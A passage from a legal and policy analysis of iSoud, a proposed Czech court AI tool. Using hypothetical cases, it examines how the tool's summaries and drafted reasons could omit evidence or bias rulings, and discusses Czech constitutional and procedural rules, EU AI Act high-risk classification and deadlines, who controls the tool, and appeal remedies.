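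A checking tool could therefore bring the judge closer to deciding such cases, because somebody would finally look at the dates and the sums. This is especially valuable because the customer is silent and won't point out mistakes. The tool would help by listing the requirements with links to the file. Arguments for the phone company, written after the judge has chosen to let it win, would add almost nothing and might hide a defect that the list would expose.

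### A custody dispute

In a hypothetical case, two separated parents in Plzeň have a nine-year-old daughter. The mother has found a better job in Brno and wants to take her there. The father wants her to stay at her school. The social worker who reported on the case cautiously favours her staying. At the hearing, the girl says she would like to stay, but the judge notices that she glances at her father before each answer.

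This glance may be the most important evidence in the case, and no uploaded document contains it. A summary of the filings would give the judge the parents' accusations and the social worker's conclusion, which are the least useful part of what the judge has to weigh. The judge also has more than two options. The girl could live mostly with one parent, divide her time between them in several ways, or stay in Plzeň until the end of the school year and then move.

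In a case like this, the judge decides what would be best for the girl by weighing the facts, and the written reasons record that process. If the judge enters "stay with the father" and the model supplies the reasons, they will probably rely on the report and the girl's stated wish, because those are in the file. The judge's doubts about that wish will be missing unless the judge adds them. The text may also list the mother's failings at length, since its purpose is to support a result against her, even though she has to cooperate with the father for another nine years.

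Úlehlová argues that a human judge can consider the moral side of a case and exceptional circumstances, while algorithms generally work from statistical patterns and past decisions. Current language models discuss moral questions more capably than that description suggests. The stronger objection is that the model was not present at the hearing. Úlehlová also notes that biased training data are particularly dangerous in family cases, for example if past rulings habitually favoured mothers or fathers.

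iSoud could still put the dates of earlier hearings and reports in order. Its makers have not announced whether they want judges to use it for custody, but they could sensibly turn off the arguments for such cases and keep the summary.

### An appeal against a judgment that iSoud helped to write

Suppose Dvořáková has lost. The first judge worked from the summary, so the judgment explains the limitation period well but never mentions the letter. Dvořáková appeals, and an appeal judge uploads the judgment and her appeal to the same system.

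An appeal is meant to have someone else look at the case afresh. If the same model helps to write the judgment and then summarises it for the people reviewing it, their review is less independent than it appears. The designers of the British drafting tool found that the search results with the highest similarity scores often repeated the judge's own input almost word for word. A judge could mistake this repetition for independent support. An appeal judge who finds that iSoud's summary agrees perfectly with the judgment might make the same mistake.

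Appeal courts usually sit in panels, which should protect against one person's oversight. Suppose each of three judges has a 20% chance of missing the letter. If they read the file independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all rely on one summary that has a 20% chance of omitting it, that chance is 20%, the same as for a single judge. The risk for real panels is somewhere in between, because one judge often already prepares the case for the other two.

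The judges would still vote, sign and answer for the result, so the appeal would satisfy the June agreement as the panellists worded it. At least one judge on the panel should read Dvořáková's appeal and the original file, including the annexes, before anyone opens the summary, so that the appeal is a real second decision.

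## What Czech and EU law require

Úlehlová (2025) found that no Czech statute deals specifically with AI in the courts, and there is little sign that this has changed. In May 2026 the High Court in Prague answered a request for information that apparently concerned evidence made or altered with AI. It cited the Constitution and a legal commentary but no law on AI, and said that judges have no binding instructions on how to proceed in this area (Vrchní soud v Praze, 2026). The limits on iSoud therefore come from general rules about judges and trials and from the EU's AI Act.

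### Rules that are older than AI

Article 82 of the Constitution makes judges independent in performing their office. Article 95 requires them to decide according to statutes and the international treaties that form part of Czech law. iSoud's output is neither a statute nor a treaty, so a judge may ignore it without explaining why and may not use it as the legal ground for a ruling.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms, which has constitutional force, guarantees everyone a fair trial and their lawful judge. Each court assigns cases by a schedule it fixes in advance, so that nobody can pick a convenient judge for a particular dispute. Úlehlová warns of "algorithmic delegation", in which the real power to decide passes to the people who create or run the algorithm, even though the assigned judge stays the same. Suppose a developer sets iSoud to skip handwritten annexes because text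 recognition often misreads them. In the invented loan dispute, iSoud's summary would then omit Navrátil's letter. If the judge relied on that summary, the developer would in effect have decided Dvořáková's case without knowing it existed.

Section 132 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the court to weigh each piece of evidence separately and all of it together, and to consider carefully everything that has come to light. Under Section 157, the written reasons must explain which facts the court found proved, what evidence it relied on, why it did not take other evidence and how it applied the law. A judge cannot properly meet these requirements from a summary of the filings.

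Section 157 also sets two rules that matter for software that writes reasons. Courts may not copy the parties' factual submissions from the file, which a summarising model could easily do. The written reasons must also agree with those the judge announced in court. Czech judges normally announce the outcome with brief reasons and write the full version later. If the judge tells Dvořáková in court that the letter was about a different debt, and iSoud later produces a stronger argument that the letter is a forgery, the judge can't switch to that argument. A judge who uses iSoud after the hearing would therefore need to enter the announced reasons as well as the outcome.

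### The ministry's rules and the judges

The Ministry of Justice regulates information security on the sector's computers through its Instruction No. 5/2022. In September 2025 it was collecting comments on an amendment that would add a policy on AI, according to Malý. The draft treats AI as an aid and not a substitute for professional judgment. It requires users to verify AI output and sets rules on sensitive information and on permitted and forbidden tools. The final wording may differ.

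Whether such a policy binds judges depends on what it regulates. According to the commentary quoted by Vrchní soud v Praze, nobody may direct a judge's decisions, whether by general rules or individual instructions. A ban on pasting case files into an unapproved chatbot protects data without directing any decision, and the ministry can enforce it by blocking the website. But a ministry order to follow iSoud's draft or record a reason for departing from it would interfere with judges' decisions, which the Constitution forbids.

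The duty to verify output is harder to classify. It is probably compatible with judicial independence, because it does not favour any result. But breaching it would not by itself make a ruling unlawful. An appeal court would look at whether the facts, the law and the reasons were right, and they could be right even if the judge had checked nothing.

### Is iSoud a high-risk system?

The AI Act is an EU regulation and applies directly in the Czech Republic. It places special duties on high-risk systems. For software like iSoud, the question is whether its intended use is on the list in Annex III of the Act and, if so, whether it can escape the label because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains. The test has three steps:

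1. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, the intended user must be a judicial authority or someone acting on its behalf. iSoud is meant for judges, so it passes this step. The same software in the office of Navrátil's lawyer would not, because the European Commission's draft guidelines leave lawyers' own tools out of this category, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.
2. The system must be meant to help that authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts.
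3. The exception in Article 6(3) must not apply. It is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also be limited to a narrow procedural task, an improvement to work a person has already completed, the detection of patterns in past decisions, or a preparatory task. A system that profiles people can never use the exception.

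The test is what the provider intends the system to do, not how an individual judge uses it. Microsoft's Copilot is a general assistant, and it does not become a court system when a judge asks it to draft a judgment. iSoud could therefore face much stricter rules than a tool that some judges already use for similar work.

Brejlová describes functions that differ a good deal in how close they come to judging:

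| Function | Does it help to interpret facts or apply law? | Could the exception cover it on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from files and pictures | Hardly | Yes, as a narrow procedural task |
| Replacing names and restoring them | No, since the Act's preamble treats pseudonymisation as ancillary | It would not need the exception |
| Summarising the filings | Yes, because it selects the facts | Perhaps, as a preparatory task |
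| Writing arguments for the chosen outcome | Yes, all of it | Very unlikely |

Someone could argue on two grounds that iSoud does not belong in the high-risk category. First, the judge chooses the outcome before the system writes any arguments, so those arguments cannot influence the outcome, and the system only improves on a decision a person has already made. Second, the project calls its product *podklady* (supporting papers), which sounds like preparatory work.

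These arguments undermine each other, because the draft material is preparatory only if the judge has not finished deciding, and in that case a persuasive text can still influence the result. The comparison with improving completed work is also weak. The Act's preamble gives the example of polishing the language of a document that someone has already drafted, but in iSoud's case the reasons do not exist until the model writes them. The summary comes before the judge's choice, so it can influence the outcome directly, as it does when it leaves out Navrátil's letter.

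The European Commission also includes drafting tools of this kind among its examples of high-risk systems. The example on its AI Act Service Desk is a system that analyses the facts and submissions, identifies the applicable law and case law, and drafts judgments or parts of them. Nobody has shown that iSoud looks up case law, but it can hardly produce an argument that a claim is time-barred without identifying a rule on limitation.

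The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification for consultation in May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities are expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Based on its published description, iSoud is very probably high-risk because it would produce draft material. A tool that only summarised filings would be harder to classify.

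The makers might try to split iSoud into a summariser and a separate drafting tool, so that only the drafting tool was high-risk. This may not work if judges use the two together. The draft guidelines deny the exception to complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions, according to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. Custody disputes could cause another problem, because a text on which parent is more dependable comes close to profiling, which EU law defines as the automated evaluation of personal aspects of someone's life, such as their behaviour or reliability.

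### What would follow from the label

The Act divides the duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. For iSoud, the provider could be the High Court, the ministry or the body behind CENDAI, but probably not the company that supplies the language model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, which would normally be the judge's court.

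| Duty | Who must fulfil it | What it could mean for iSoud |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks and achieve suitable accuracy | Provider | Measure how often summaries omit important facts, and give the accuracy figures in the instructions |
| Document and register the system | Provider | Put the owner's name and the system's purpose on record |
| Keep automatic logs | Provider and court | Exclude them from automatic deletion for at least six months |
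| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Court | Do this before the first real case |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Court | Train judges and give them time to check |
| Inform the people affected | Court | Tell Dvořáková and Navrátil that the judge is using iSoud |

The makers would therefore have to document several things they have not yet published, including who owns iSoud and how accurate it is.

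Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. Úlehlová argues that this oversight is more than a formality and that a court cannot lawfully use a high-risk system without it. In iSoud, the judge would be both the user and the overseer. A "reject" button would meet the literal requirement that the judge can disregard the output, but links from the draft to the case file would improve oversight more. The experiments on people checking AI's work are a good reason to test the whole arrangement on judges first.

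Under Article 26, a deployer must inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This protects only natural persons, so if a phone company sued a customer, the court would have to inform the customer but not the company. Article 86 gives a person who believes that a decision based on a high-risk system's output has harmed their fundamental rights the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

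The timing of the notice matters more than its wording. If Dvořáková learns before the hearing that the judge will work from an AI summary, her lawyer can draw attention to annex 4, but if she first learns it from the last line of the ruling, she can only appeal. Úlehlová says courts should state in the decision that AI generated it, even if a judge then reviewed it, and expects that the Czech procedural codes may need new rules on informing the parties. A party can't guess which mistakes to look for without knowing that software prepared the text. Some judges will object that they don't disclose which assistant drafted a ruling either, and the comparison is fair in some ways, but EU law has no equivalent duty for assistants. Courts could send a short notice with the summons, naming the functions they use, at almost no cost.

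### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. Older texts, including Úlehlová's article, give the original date of 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the start and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. If judges begin using iSoud "within months", they will do so before these duties apply.

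If iSoud launches before the duties for high-risk systems begin, it could have even longer to comply. Article 111(2) of the original Act exempted high-risk systems that were already in use when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. Systems meant for public authorities still had to comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), published after the Omnibus, still has an entry for August 2030, so the later deadline has probably survived.

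If it has, and if courts count as public authorities for this purpose, the launch date could move the compliance deadline by up to 32 months. A system that starts in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, while one that starts a month later would have to comply at once. The project might lose the extra time by making a significant change to the design. Replacing the language model could well count as one, and suppliers retire old models so often that iSoud is unlikely to still be using its first model in 2030.

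The makers would gain little by relying on the grace period. They would have to meet the requirements eventually, and building logs and links to the case file into a new system is cheaper than adding them three years later. The Constitution, the procedural codes and data protection law apply from the first day.

### Who controls the tool

The ministry runs much of the courts' technology, and the executive often has a stake in the outcome of a case. The state owns land, signs contracts and pays compensation, so it appears in ordinary civil disputes. In the administrative courts, a public authority is a party to nearly every case. The ministry itself acts for the state when someone claims damages for a court's unlawful decision or excessive delay. A judge hearing such a claim could be using draft material from a system that the defendant operates.

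Every assistant of this kind works from standing instructions that its users rarely see, and changing them could influence the results without tampering with any individual case. An instruction such as "examine claimed losses strictly and point out missing evidence" would help defendants in damages claims, including the state, which defends many, even though it looks like a matter of quality. The language model's supplier could cause a similar shift by accident when it updates the model.

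The logs are also sensitive because they would record choices a judge discarded, which reveal far more than published decisions do. They could show that a judge first asked for arguments to grant a claim, read them, and then asked for arguments to dismiss it. A court president or ministry official with access could compare how often judges change their minds or reject the drafts. France banned such comparisons in 2019, even when they use only published decisions. Úlehlová notes that anyone who reuses data identifying judges to evaluate, compare or predict their decisions risks up to five years in prison.

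The ministry and the High Court presented IDatabáze and the chatbot Čenda as the result of a new approach to cooperation between the executive and the judiciary, which they intended to develop further, according to Vrchní soud v Praze. Such cooperation is fairly harmless for a searchable database or a public help service, but a tool that writes reasons for rulings needs a clearer division of powers. The ministry could pay for the servers and maintain them, while a group of judges from different levels of the courts approved the standing instructions and every change to them. Publishing those instructions would let lawyers check them for bias. Each court could keep its own logs.

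Úlehlová proposes a central authority with technical, legal and ethical expertise to approve tools for the courts, audit them regularly and investigate complaints. In many other European countries a judicial council, the judiciary's self-governing body, would take on this role, but the Czech Republic has none, so a new body would be needed. She also expects the Office for Personal Data Protection to supervise compliance with the AI Act in cooperation with the Ministry of Justice. That would be awkward for iSoud, since the ministry might be helping to supervise its own system. The AI Act limits the danger somewhat by forbidding supervisors to interfere with courts when they act judicially.

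Canada has a model that the Czech courts could adapt. Its federal institutions must assess an automated decision system before they introduce it, place it in one of four risk categories and publish the assessment. The Canadian rules do not cover courts, but publishing a similar assessment of iSoud would resolve many of the questions about control before judges began using it.

### What a party could do about a flawed ruling

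If Dvořáková loses because the summary omitted the letter, she normally has 15 days from receiving the ruling to appeal. She only needs to argue that the court overlooked evidence she had submitted and gave no reason for doing so. The Constitutional Court has long treated such unexplained omissions as a breach of the right to a fair trial. She doesn't need to prove that the judge used iSoud. An appeal based only on the use of AI would be much weaker, since no Czech rule makes a ruling invalid for that reason.

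An AI error may not be enough on its own to overturn an official decision, as a case in Liberec shows. A municipal police radar caught a driver going 16 km/h over the limit. The authorities eventually dropped the case because of a formal mistake, although the driver had admitted being at the wheel. The driver still went to court, having discovered that the official had relied, without checking, on judgments that AI had invented. Pokorný reported in August 2026 that the court nevertheless upheld the decision.

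The facts suggest two possible grounds for that result, though neither is the court's stated reasoning. One is that the driver had escaped a fine and so had lost nothing, while Czech administrative courts protect people whose rights a decision has infringed. The other is that the decision was correct even without the invented judgments. The difference matters for iSoud. If the driver's case failed because the decision did no harm, it has little bearing on Dvořáková, who has lost 240,000 crowns. If the court disregarded the false citations because the rest of the reasoning was sound, the same approach could let a court ruling stand despite an invented judgment, provided its result was right.

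The regional office took a stricter view of what is probably the same decision. The official had used Microsoft 365 Copilot to search for case law, according to the office's reply to an information request, *Užití AI při zpracování rozhodnutí* (Krajský úřad Libereckého kraje, 2026). An internal directive in force since August 2025 made employees responsible for any AI output they used, and the office acknowledged that the official should have verified the sources. It planned to ask the Ministry of Transport to review the decision and to recommend annulling it. The duty to verify resembles the one in the justice ministry's draft policy. If this was the same case, the office's duty to verify did not prevent the invented judgments from reaching the driver.

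Czech law generally excludes appeals over sums of up to 10,000 crowns, so a customer who loses a case over a 4,300-crown debt to a phone company could usually only turn to the Constitutional Court, which rarely takes up such small amounts. Courts are also most likely to automate the drafting of rulings on routine claims like these. A court that used iSoud for them should check a random sample of its rulings itself, because no higher court will normally see the mistakes.

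People without a lawyer are at a disadvantage even where they can appeal, because they may not notice that a cited judgment is false. Úlehlová suggests that courts could appoint a representative for someone who would otherwise be at a technological disadvantage, using the rule they now apply mainly to people who cannot afford one.

If an appeal comes too late to prevent a loss, for instance because Navrátil has become insolvent in the meantime, Dvořáková could sue the state, but not the judge, for damages. According to Úlehlová, the state could recover the money from the judge only in cases of intent or gross negligence. No Czech court appears to have decided whether signing an unread AI draft is gross negligence. The Ministry of Justice would represent the state in the lawsuit. If it also ran iSoud, it would hold the records that could show whether the system had left out her letter.
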